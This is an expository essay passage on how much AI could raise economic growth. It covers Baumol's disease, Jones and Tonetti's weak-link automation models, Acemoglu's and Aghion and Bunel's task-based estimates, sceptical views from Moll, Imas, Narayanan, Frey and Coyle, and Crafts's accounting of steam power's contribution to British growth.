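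In *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), the economist William Nordhaus looked for Baumol's pattern in US industry data for 1948 to 2001. He found that industries with slow productivity growth had rising relative prices and falling relative output. Their share of the economy nevertheless rose, which lowered overall productivity growth. The real economy therefore lies between Baumol's two extremes. People bought relatively less from the slow industries as prices there rose, but still spent a larger share of their money on them, as one would expect if σ between industries is below 1. Rising incomes could produce part of the same pattern, since richer people tend to spend a larger share of their income on things like health care.

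Productivity in services is also hard to measure, a problem that *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* examines. If a hospital cures more of its patients but the statistics count only treatments, an improving industry looks stagnant. That would make the Baumol effect look stronger than it is.

### From slow sectors to weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this kind of reasoning to AI. US income per person has grown steadily at about 2% a year for 150 years, and not even electricity or the internet visibly changed that rate. Perhaps growth would have slowed without such inventions, in which case AI might only keep it at 2% for a while longer. Jones calls this view pessimistic but possible.

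He thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, and that it will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He expects the gains to come late because some essential tasks, called weak links, hold total output down. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because cold weather had made some rubber seals brittle, although most of its other parts were working.

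Jobs contain weak links too. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. Jones's explanation is that reading scans is only part of their job. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had available in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to decide what to calculate. But deciding what to calculate is thinking, so cognitive automation could remove this weak link. The limit would then move to something else, possibly something physical.

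### Infinitely good at some of the tasks

Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti turn this into a model. An economy has a fixed list of tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is below 1. Within a single task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, so firms use whichever is cheaper. Firms can therefore easily replace a person with a machine on one task, but it is hard to make up for a shortage of one task with more of another.

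Now put the tasks into two groups. AI becomes infinitely productive at the first group, Y₁, and nothing changes in the second, Y₀. Total output Y follows

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₀Y₀^((σ−1)/σ)

where a₁ and a₀ are weights. Because σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the first term on the right gets smaller as Y₁ gets larger. In a competitive market, each term's fraction of the sum equals that group's cost share. If the first group has cost share s and its output becomes infinite, its term disappears and the sum falls to 1−s of what it was. Raising both sides to the power σ/(σ−1) gives the effect on output, which rises by a factor of

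(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

The formula is easiest to understand when σ is one half, because the exponent in the first equation is then −1 and the tasks behave like stages of a job that must be done in sequence. If thinking takes up a third of the time each job takes and then becomes instant, each job takes two thirds as long, and the economy completes 1.5 times as many jobs in the same period.

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work as a whole accounts for half of all pay for labour, or about a third of GDP. The table shows how many times larger output becomes. Its last column relaxes one of the formula's assumptions.

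| σ | Infinite software | Infinite cognitive work | Infinite cognitive work, displaced workers take other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.19 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.38 | 4.68 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3, based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. At that value, the economy would become only 19% larger if every kind of thinking that people are now paid to do became free and unlimited. This is a one-time increase in output, which would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth if spread over ten years. The formula holds fixed the stock of capital and the set of tasks that machines perform. It also leaves out any new technology that the extra thinking might produce, which is what proponents of explosive growth are mainly counting on.

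It also leaves the output of all other tasks unchanged, so the programmers and accountants whom AI replaces produce nothing afterwards. In the last column, they move to the remaining human tasks, doubling the number of people who do them. If they were as good at this work as the people already there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be 48% instead of 19%. That is probably too optimistic for the first few years, because accountants need time to retrain as electricians. Erdil and Besiroglu's hundredfold gain depends on the same assumption.

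When σ is low, most of the gain comes from fairly modest progress. At σ = 0.3, doubling the output of cognitive work raises GDP by 14%, and increasing it further without limit adds only another 5 points. At σ = 0.75, doubling it raises GDP by 24%, and further increases can add more than 200 points. People who disagree about σ will therefore disagree about whether it matters to the economy how far AI surpasses people at thinking.

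The published version of Jones's essay contains a similar calculation. According to Conversable Economist, a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published it, replacing all cognitive labour would raise GDP by 19% even if that labour made up half of all economic inputs. With s at one half, the formula gives a gain of 19% when σ is 0.2 and 35% when σ is 0.3. A figure of about 19% can therefore come from quite different assumptions about cognitive labour's share of the economy.

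### What automation contributed after 1950

Jones and Tonetti also use the model to estimate how much of past US growth came from automation, and one of their estimates is zero. To see why, suppose a warehouse pays people $20 an hour to pack boxes. It buys a packing machine as soon as the machine can do an hour's work for $20, so the switch itself saves nothing. The savings come later, if the machine keeps improving and the people would not have.

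Growth in TFP then has two parts. The first is how fast people get better at the tasks they do, together with any general improvement in the economy. The second is how much faster machines improve than people, multiplied by capital's share of income. Neither rate appears directly in the statistics, so Jones and Tonetti infer them from what they call the automation rate, the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year.

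In US private business from 1950 to 2023, labour productivity, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year. Some of that growth happens even if people don't get better at their tasks, because workers who lose some tasks to machines can concentrate on the rest. In the model, this effect equals the automation rate divided by 1−σ. With an automation rate of 1.7% and σ at 0.3, it is 2.4% a year, slightly more than the whole increase. That leaves −0.1% a year for improvement by people and everything else. TFP grew by 1.2% a year, all of which must therefore have come from better machines. Since capital earned about 35% of income, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

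The corresponding gap is at least 3.2 points in agriculture, computers, motor vehicles, retailing and software, reaching 9.5 points in computers. The small measured improvement in people excludes the benefits of better education, which the official data already subtract. Jones and Tonetti suggest comparing a graduate of 1950 with one of today at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer, and they doubt that today's graduate would be much better.

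These gaps are lower bounds if the tasks that machines take over tend to use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines are often good at things people find hard, such as chess, and bad at things people find easy, such as walking. Tasks that people are bad at take a lot of labour, so if the paradox holds, they should be among the first to be automated.

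Jones and Tonetti get the other answer, 87%, by imagining that from 1950 onwards machines kept improving at their historical rate but took over no new tasks. The machines' tasks would have become cheaper each year and, with σ below 1, would have taken a shrinking share of spending, like goods in Baumol's model. By 2023 capital's share of income would have been almost zero instead of 42%, and further improvements in machines would hardly have mattered. TFP growth would have been about 1 percentage point a year lower, or 87% of actual growth. Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed half of later TFP growth in retailing and software, 57% in motor vehicles and 20% in computers.

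Jones and Tonetti recognize that inventors would probably not have kept improving machines at the same pace if nobody could put them to new uses. Still, in their model, most growth since 1950 came from machines taking over more kinds of work, rather than from machines getting better at work they already did. If that continues, AI's effect on growth will depend more on how many tasks it can take over than on how well it performs any of them.

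### Two speeds and three endings

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas speed up automation, which raises output and so funds more research, with the same diminishing returns (λ = 1 and φ = −2) as in the previous section's examples. They run the model at two speeds. In one version, machines improve at the rate they did in private business as a whole, and in the other, the entire economy behaves like the computer industry. They set σ at 0.3 in both.

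If history continues, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than they would be with steady 2% growth. In the computer-like economy, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In a slightly faster version, from slides Jones presented in May 2026, growth is 13% in 2040.

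The second version is closer to a thought experiment than a forecast. It begins in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, about twice the US economy's actual rate. But a similar acceleration could start later, and the run shows that weak links delay explosive growth but don't rule it out. Jones illustrates the delay with self-driving cars, citing the more than twenty years since a 2005 race organized by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

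What happens in the very long run depends on the last few tasks, and Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities.

In the first, people always keep some tasks, such as calming a patient with dementia at night or running a kindergarten. Jones and Tonetti set this permanent share at 3% in their simulations. Machines eventually become so productive at everything else that only the human tasks limit output, and growth falls to the rate at which people improve, assumed to be 0.5% a year. Income rises enormously before growth slows to that rate. By their measure, people now perform 19% of tasks. The model's equations imply that cutting this to 3%, with machines abundant for all other tasks, would make output per person about 18 times as large, even if people got no better at anything. With growth of 2% a year, the same rise would take almost 150 years.

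In the second, machines take over every task by some date, and growth explodes as the previous section described. If automation continues at its historical pace, income would become infinite only after about two centuries, according to Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a seminar that Jones and Tonetti gave in February 2026.

The third possibility is that the human share keeps shrinking towards zero without reaching it. Capital's share of income then falls as better machines make their tasks cheaper, and rises as more tasks are automated. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations these two effects roughly balance, and capital's share stays near 36%. But *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that do more in a task as data about it accumulate, and there the spread of automation outweighs the Baumol effect even with σ below 1, so capital's share grows.

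Whether growth explodes in this third case depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which measures how strongly ideas, output and automation reinforce one another. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. If Φ is below 1, income per person eventually grows at a steady rate of Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth. Φ is about 2 for the computer-like economy and 0.95 for private business. With population growing by 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 gives long-run growth of 19% a year, so even the version in which history continues ends up growing almost ten times as fast as today. But it gets there extremely slowly, and the three cases are impossible to tell apart for the next 75 years.

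### An automation rate from ChatGPT

Nearly all of these results depend on the automation rate, which no statistical agency publishes. To obtain it, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list about a hundred essential tasks for each sector and estimate, roughly decade by decade, how far machines had taken over each one. The estimates for private business averaged 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

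Anyone can repeat the method, but it is rough. The model's instructions for car manufacturing, which Jones and Tonetti reprint, refer to "the fraction of farms that have automated the task", presumably a leftover from the agriculture version. More seriously, the list includes only tasks that people were already doing in 1950. Jones and Tonetti treat a newer activity, such as repairing a computer, as a new way of performing some older task. If people have moved into genuinely new work, the list overstates how much of today's work machines have taken over, and the estimated automation rate is too high.

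A lower automation rate would change the findings a great deal. When Jones and Tonetti halve it, the gap between how fast machines and people improve in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In software, machines would have improved more slowly than people. By the arithmetic above, halving the rate in private business means that workers' concentration on fewer tasks accounts for only about 1.2 of the 2.3 points of labour productivity growth. The other 1.1 points come from improvement by people or in the economy generally, which is nearly enough to explain all TFP growth without machines improving faster than people.

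Halving the rate is a less extreme test than it sounds. It is equivalent to lowering ChatGPT's estimate of the share of private business tasks that machines performed in 2023 from 81% to 64%, and it is hard to say which figure is closer to the truth. The choice of σ matters less, though still quite a lot. Freezing automation in 1950 removes 57% of total growth if σ is 0.1 and 134% if σ is 0.5. The second figure means that TFP would have fallen without new automation.

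The long-run forecasts are even more fragile. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula that links Φ to the automation rate. With their other values, Φ reaches 1, the threshold for explosive growth, when the rate is about 1.75% a year. Their estimate is 1.7%, so a tiny upward revision would turn steady growth into an explosion, while halving the rate would lower long-run growth in income per person from 19% a year to about 1.3%. The estimates in their January 2026 draft implied explosive growth. In that draft, they also put the gap between machines and people at 5 points or more and attributed essentially all TFP growth since 1950 to automation. They called the ChatGPT estimate the key "weak link" in those results, and they still describe the March version as preliminary.

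The forecasts for the next few decades have been much more stable. If history continues, the forecast gain in income by 2060 was 19% in January, 13% in March and 15% in Jones's slides in May. This is partly because every version starts from 2% growth and speeds up only gradually, so a different Φ makes little difference for a long time.

That stability helps only if AI continues the historical pattern. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between economists and AI researchers largely to the economists' belief in weak links. But Jones and Tonetti's slow and fast simulations have the same σ and differ in how fast machines improve and take over new tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) bases its case on that speed, arguing that general-purpose robots will be able to do most of the remaining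 human work by around 2030.

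## The case for slow and modest effects

AI's ability to do a task well adds nothing to output until somebody pays for AI to do it. Companies have to find uses for the technology, change how they work, and sell whatever extra they produce. Economists who emphasize these steps usually agree that AI is important, and some who share their view compare it with the Industrial Revolution. But they expect adoption to be slow. They think growth will rise by at most two or three percentage points over the next ten or fifteen years, and possibly by much less than one.

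Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, gave the usual reason for expecting slow and modest effects in a comment for *AI and Growth*, the Kent Clark Center's survey of economists. He called the uncertainty huge but wrote that large effects would need applications that did not exist yet, and that companies would then need time to perfect them and adopt them in complex organizations.

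### One formula, two answers

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years. It multiplies the share of GDP from tasks AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. This is the parcel firm calculation applied to a whole country. For the firm, an 80% saving on a fifth of its costs reduced its total costs by 16%.

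Each of the two numbers is a product of two others. AI will affect a task if it can help with it and if using it there is profitable. The saving depends on how far labour costs fall and on how much of the task's value is labour, since AI doesn't lower other costs such as office space. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula and got an answer ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, sets out the two groups of inputs.

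| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI could help with | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI is profitable | 23% | 50% |
| Average saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value of those tasks | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 |

Acemoglu's first two inputs multiply to 4.6%. This is presumably the source of the figure he gave Bloomberg when he said AI would take over or heavily assist only about 5% of jobs within a decade. "You're not going to get an economic revolution out of that 5%," he said. *What if everyone is wrong about what AI does?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, quotes these remarks.

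The papers differ most in their estimates of how much work AI could help with. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a 2023 study of whether a language model could greatly reduce the time each task in a job takes. Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require. It is a share of US tasks, which they assume is similar to the share of GDP.

Both papers base their estimates of the saving in labour costs on the same few experiments. One found a 40% gain for analysts, and another found a 14% gain for customer service staff in their first month with an AI assistant. Acemoglu's 27% is the average of the two. Aghion and Bunel used the 25% gain that the customer service staff reached after a few months, and added a 56% gain among programmers, which Acemoglu had left out because the experiment tested too narrow a task. That brings the average to 40%. Choices of this kind are hard to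 settle, and Aghion and Bunel consider anything from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year defensible.

They also estimated AI's effect by direct analogy with earlier technologies. AI would add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it matched electricity's effect in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 if it matched the computer boom in the United States after 1995. In either case, they expect productivity to reach a higher level but not to grow faster permanently, because the extra growth from using AI to produce goods and services ends once the whole economy has adopted it.

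### Inputs that have aged

Progress in AI since 2024 has made most of Acemoglu's inputs out of date. The estimate that AI could help with 20% of the economy concerned the language models of 2023. The 27% saving comes from early assistants that drafted short texts or suggested replies to customers, before companies had agents that could write and test whole programs.

The 23% figure was doubtful from the start. It comes from a study of computer vision, which found that at the prices of the time, US firms would save money by using AI in only 23% of the vision tasks it could do. Aghion and Bunel object that computer vision is a different technology and that the figure holds only if AI never gets cheaper. The same study projects that about half of the tasks would become profitable within ten years if costs fall by 22% a year, and about 80% if costs halve every year. Labour's share of the value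 is the only figure that doesn't depend on how good AI is.

More capable AI does not by itself make the productivity gain large. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, models three scenarios for the years to 2030. In the modest one, AI affects 20% of tasks and people use it for 20% of the work in them, close to what Acemoglu assumed. In the extreme one, those figures are 50% and 60%, and AI makes the work it is used for 2.2 times as productive. By the MIT Stone Center's conversion, AI adds 0.12 percentage points to annual TFP growth in the modest scenario and 2.1 in the extreme one.

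GDP growth in the extreme scenario nevertheless reaches 15% a year by 2030. That rate is for the final year only, and GDP also grows when people add capital, which a TFP formula leaves out. The formula is also an approximation that works best for small changes, so it is a poor guide to a scenario like this one.

Within its range, though, the formula gives limited gains even under generous assumptions. If AI can help with 60% of the economy, is profitable to use everywhere it can help, and halves labour costs there, the gain over ten years is 17%, or about 1.6% a year. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) uses a more detailed calculation for 65 US industries and puts the gain at up to 0.9 percentage points a year. In its estimates, the gains are largest in knowledge-intensive services and smallest in manual work.

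### What the formula leaves out

Acemoglu's paper lists four ways AI could affect work. It could replace people at some tasks, help them with others, improve machines that already work without people (in stock control, for example), and create new tasks. Noahpinion objects that the estimate counts only the first two. Acemoglu does discuss new tasks, but mainly harmful ones such as producing misinformation, although he had earlier used the same kind of model to study the growth that useful new tasks bring.

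Leaving out new tasks and new kinds of business is a serious omission, because past technologies had much of their effect through them. It is also hard to fix, because nobody can list the tasks that a technology will create. A careful forecaster who counts only what is measurable will therefore tend to underestimate the effect.

The other gap is AI's effect on science. In *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, Maxwell Tabarrok accuses Acemoglu of claiming to cover all of AI's economic effects and then "immediately cutting out analysis of the most important channels". He argues that productivity growth might double if researchers in more fields could use computing power to make discoveries. If technology improves by 1% a year, such a doubling would add one percentage point to annual growth, more than Aghion and Bunel's entire estimate.

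Aghion and Bunel agree that their figure leaves out AI's effect on research, which they say could raise growth permanently. They don't estimate this effect, partly because they cannot tell when it would begin. A discovery also has to become a product that people use before it raises output, so its effect could easily come after a ten-year forecast ends. The two estimates are best read as measuring only how much today's economy gains from doing its existing tasks more cheaply.

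### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas explain why they doubt the much higher forecasts common inside AI companies. They cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has talked of growth of 10 to 15% a year, and an Anthropic researcher who advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. They take the second remark to mean growth of 100% a year, but it could also mean two doublings in a decade, which would take only about 15% a year.

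Moll and Imas do not doubt the technology. They think the explosion in capabilities that AI researchers predicted is already happening, and link to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They also accept that a textbook growth model with harmless-looking numbers can produce explosive growth once capital replaces labour. Their claim is that such models quietly assume five things:

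1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever machines have taken over.
3. Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. Technology improves explosively because AI automates research.

They doubt that automation will be fast because they think AI works with "long and variable lags", as Milton Friedman said of monetary policy. They suspect that people in the industry see their own work changing quickly and assume the rest of the economy is changing at the same pace.

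The assumption about spending fails if people want things that machines cannot fully produce. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs, goods that depend on a relationship with another person, and scarce physical inputs, all of which can be weak links. *What will be scarce?*, an essay on Imas's blog, predicts that a growing share of spending will go to goods and services that people value partly for who provided them. It compares this with the shift of 40% of American workers off farms.

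The condition about cyber incidents is too strict if taken literally. Attacks that cost the economy the same fraction of output every year lower its level but not its growth rate. To cut growth from 15% to 10%, the fraction lost would have to rise by about 4 percentage points every year. This could happen for a few years if attackers stayed ahead of defenders, but predicting it is a much stronger claim than predicting that some incidents will occur.

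Double-digit growth also may not need all five. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated 30% growth with no new technology, so an economy with cheap enough AI workers could sustain double-digit growth for a while without explosive progress in research.

Moll and Imas call growth above 10% in the next ten to fifteen years "extremely unlikely" and suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, though they don't call it a forecast. This is far above what the task formula gives. After ten years, an economy growing by 2% a year is 22% larger. Adding Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to annual growth makes that 23%, and adding Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 makes it 30%. At 4.5% a year, it would be 55%. People who share the "slow" label therefore disagree with one another by more than many of them disagree with the optimists' milder scenarios.

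### A bet on 2033

Moll has bet money against explosive growth. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho win unless inflation-adjusted US output per person grows by at least 15% within a year at some point before the end of 2033. Only growth beyond the previous peak counts, as in the definition of explosive growth. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics later count AI systems.

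William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen took the other side of the bet, staking $60,000 against $240,000. MacAskill expects AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. But at those odds they break even if their chance of winning is 20%, so they could take the bet without thinking fast growth is likely. Cash would probably also matter less to them in an economy that had just grown by 15%, which gives them a reason to want better odds than their true estimates imply. MacAskill's winnings would go to charity.

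The bet tests a weaker claim than the article makes. Growth of 12% a year from 2030 onwards would win Moll the money but prove Moll and Imas wrong. Slow growth until 2033 wouldn't settle their claim either, because it also covers later years.

### Reorganizing takes longer than buying

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor call their view "AI as normal technology". The name misleads people, because Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI transformative on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. "Normal" refers to how it affects the economy. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) divides this process into four stages: models gain abilities, companies turn those abilities into products, people begin to use the products, and organizations then rebuild themselves around them. He thinks the rebuilding takes decades, as it did in factories after electric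 motors arrived, and that it has hardly begun even in software.

Software is a good test because programmers adopted coding agents early. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work. The rest is finding out what customers need, planning, testing, maintaining the program, and understanding it well enough to take responsibility for it. If coding took no time, a team could finish at most 1.5 times as many projects, and fewer if the remaining work is growing, as Narayanan thinks it is.

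Narayanan's other evidence concerns reliability. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time is useful if it always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, because a company can hand those over and keep the others. If its failures are unpredictable, somebody has to supervise every task. Narayanan's team used two benchmarks to test models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He concludes that, for now, an agent can have any two of three properties, but not all three: being general-purpose, working where mistakes are serious, and working without supervision.

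In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan defend this position while expecting capabilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that the pace of AI's effects depends more on how fast people and organizations change than on what models can do. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. Holding this view therefore means accepting much of the muscle-to-mind argument's claim about the size of the change, but rejecting the claim that it will come faster than mechanization did.

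### Checking the machine's work

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey thinks AI also creates a bottleneck of its own, because people have to check its output. Computers mostly sped up calculation and the search for information, without changing the arithmetic or the documents people found. AI writes the document itself, and it can be wrong in ways that look right. The time it saves on a draft is therefore reduced by the time spent checking it, which Frey (2026) calls a "verification tax" in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*.

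Suppose a lawyer needs five hours to draft a motion and one hour to check it. If AI produces the draft at once and checking it takes three hours, the lawyer can file twice as many motions. If checking takes six hours, the lawyer saves no time. Skipping the check can leave errors in the motion, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell found in April 2026, when opposing lawyers discovered invented citations in one of its court filings.

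Frey contrasts the 14% gain in customer service, where the work is standardized and easy to judge, with a trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower on their own projects. That trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how fast programmers work with today's agents. The contrast between work that is easy to check and work that is hard to check is less dated. MIT Sloan's *Seeing real value from AI* likewise reports research finding that AI's economic value depends on whether people can verify its output.

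Checking is mostly thinking, so better AI could take over more of it. This is easiest where a machine can run a test, and harder where a client or a court wants a named person to be responsible, because that person will want to understand the work before signing it. Frey also worries that firms that use AI for first drafts will hire fewer junior staff and end up with fewer people who know enough to check the work.

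### Who wants the extra output

A company that can double its output will do so only if it expects to sell the extra goods. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, another post on Imas's blog, quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argued that full automation must eventually shrink a mass-market economy because the workers who lose their wages are also its customers. But that income goes instead to the owners of the machines, who can spend or invest it, and GDP includes both.

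*Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, argues that automation on a very large scale would raise the share of output that goes into investment. Suppose output grows from 100 to 150 while the invested share rises from 20% to 50%. Consumers then buy 75 instead of 80, even though output has grown by half. A shrinking consumer market could leave too little profit to pay for further innovation in AI. This is a problem for the explosive-growth models, several of which depend on high investment.

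One reply is that AI-run companies could be the customers. *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand* (cousin_it, 2026) describes a hypothetical economy in which such companies buy energy and machines from one another in order to grow. This is possible in accounting terms. GDP could rise rapidly while most people gained little, provided that some person or AI system kept choosing to reinvest.

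In *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle observes that most studies of AI are about how much it will raise productivity, and few are about what the higher productivity will be for. She argues that growth comes from unsolved problems that people care about, and that a problem stops contributing once technology has solved it. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work about three hours to buy an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth century, they had to work less than half a second. Electricity generation is now about 2% of the British economy and printing 0.5%, though the country could not do without either.

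Coyle expects the same to happen to AI. As thinking gets cheap, its share of the economy will fall, and growth will have to come from whatever people value next, which she guesses will be trust and human relationships. This is the Baumol effect with a different emphasis. Electricity could have greatly improved living standards and still have a small share today, and she doesn't suggest otherwise. Her argument is compatible with a very large gain from AI, but it is a reason to expect the gain to taper off.

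### Firms that AI runs

All these delays come from people, whom AI agents might replace. An agent could study how a company works, redesign its procedures, move its data and train its staff. It could also found a company with no old procedures to change. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious users, whereas the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Its example is the social network X, which released an untested update of its chatbot Grok. The chatbot began calling itself "MechaHitler", X briefly took it down, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions after it returned.

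The example shows that some companies will deploy AI with very little caution. But a wrong answer on a social network does the company little harm, while a hospital or an airline faces licensing rules and lawsuits. Aggressive adopters can set the pace only where they are free to enter a market and take customers from slower firms. According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis of the debate over AI and jobs, the most alarmed camp worries about competition from "AI-first businesses", while a more patient camp expects unreliable models and the difficulty of managing change to slow companies down.

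Aghion and Bunel also point out that a few large firms already control much of the data and computing power that AI needs, and could keep challengers out. They think that dominant technology firms did this after the computer boom, and that it helps explain why growth slowed.

How much new firms could speed things up depends on how fast they can grow. If companies built around AI began with 1% of the economy and doubled their share every year, they would have half of it in less than six years. How slowly the older firms reorganized would then hardly matter. If their share grew by 30% a year, which would still be very fast for a whole class of businesses, reaching half would take fifteen years.

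## What mechanization contributed to growth

The muscle-to-mind argument assumes that replacing muscle with engines caused the growth of the Industrial Revolution. If so, growth should have risen as engines spread. British growth did rise, but only gradually. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) puts GDP growth at 1.2% a year from 1770 to 1800, 1.6% from 1800 to 1830 and 2.3% from 1830 to 1860. Most of this growth came from more workers and more capital. Total factor productivity (TFP) grew by only 0.32%, 0.38% and 0.64% a year over the same periods. An older estimate put TFP growth at 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830, which fits the idea of a sudden take-off much better.

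Slow economic growth was still an achievement. Between 1770 and 1820 the British population grew by 1.13% a year, more than twice as fast as the earlier economy could have supported without falling wages. Crafts estimates that population growth this fast would once have cut real wages by about a quarter. Instead, they rose by 12% in those fifty years.

### How much came from steam

In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated how much steam added to growth in British output per worker between 1760 and 1910. He used growth accounting, in which a new technology can raise output per worker in two ways: workers get more of the new equipment (capital deepening), and the equipment gets better or cheaper (total factor productivity, or TFP, growth).

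Capital deepening is the simpler part. It equals the growth in steam power per worker, multiplied by the share of national income that steam engines earned for their owners. For the TFP part, Crafts used the social saving, the extra amount an economy would have to spend to get the same output with an older technology:

social saving = (old cost per unit − new cost per unit) × units used

Robert Fogel made this method famous with a study of American railroads. He calculated that canals and roads could have carried the railroads' traffic in 1890 at an extra cost of about 5% of GDP, and concluded that no single innovation was vital to nineteenth-century growth.

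On Crafts's figures, stationary steam engines, which drove mills and pumped water out of mines, added 0.14 percentage points a year to Britain's growth between 1870 and 1910. Capital deepening contributed 0.09 points of this. Steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year and income from the engines was 2.2% of national income, so the contribution was 3.9 × 0.022. The other 0.05 points came from cheaper steam power. The annual cost of one horsepower, including coal, labour and interest, fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. Across the 9.659 million steam horsepower Britain had by the end of the period, that saved about £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP, which is 0.05 points a year when spread over forty years.

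Crafts made similar estimates for railways and steamships. The table gives the percentage points that each added to yearly growth in output per worker.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

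Steam added almost nothing to growth in the decades usually called the Industrial Revolution. Output per worker grew by 0.31% a year between 1800 and 1830, and steam accounted for only about a fifteenth of that. Its major boost to growth began some 80 years after James Watt patented his engine in 1769 and peaked between 1850 and 1870, with railways supplying most of it. Even then, steam added less to annual growth than the 0.68 percentage points that computing and communications equipment added in the United States from 1974 to 1990.

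Crafts concluded, correctly, that steam never had a large enough effect to dominate British growth. But between 1830 and 1860, output per worker grew by an average of 0.92% a year, and steam contributed about 0.27 percentage points of that, or nearly 30%.

Over the whole 150 years, steam raised output per worker by about 29%. By the same method, computing and communications raised American output per worker by about as much between 1974 and 2001, although the American statistics adjust more fully for improvements in the quality of computers than the British figures do for steam engines. At Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.68 percentage points a year, AI would match steam's 150-year gain in less than forty years. But people who compare AI with the Industrial Revolution are usually thinking of everything that changed while steam engines were spreading, and most of the growth in that period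 did not come from steam.

### Why the engines took so long

John Kanefsky, a historian of power technology, estimated how much power British industry got from steam and water. Crafts presented these estimates alongside the cost of steam power to a typical user, in the prices of the time.

| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.5 |
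| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.0 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.0 (in 1910) |

Steam power caught up with water power only in 1830, when steam engines made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour, less than half as much as earlier engines, but water wheels needed no coal. High-pressure engines cut coal use to 5 pounds by the middle of the century and 2 pounds by the early twentieth. They needed much stronger boilers, which became practical for textile mills only in the 1840s.

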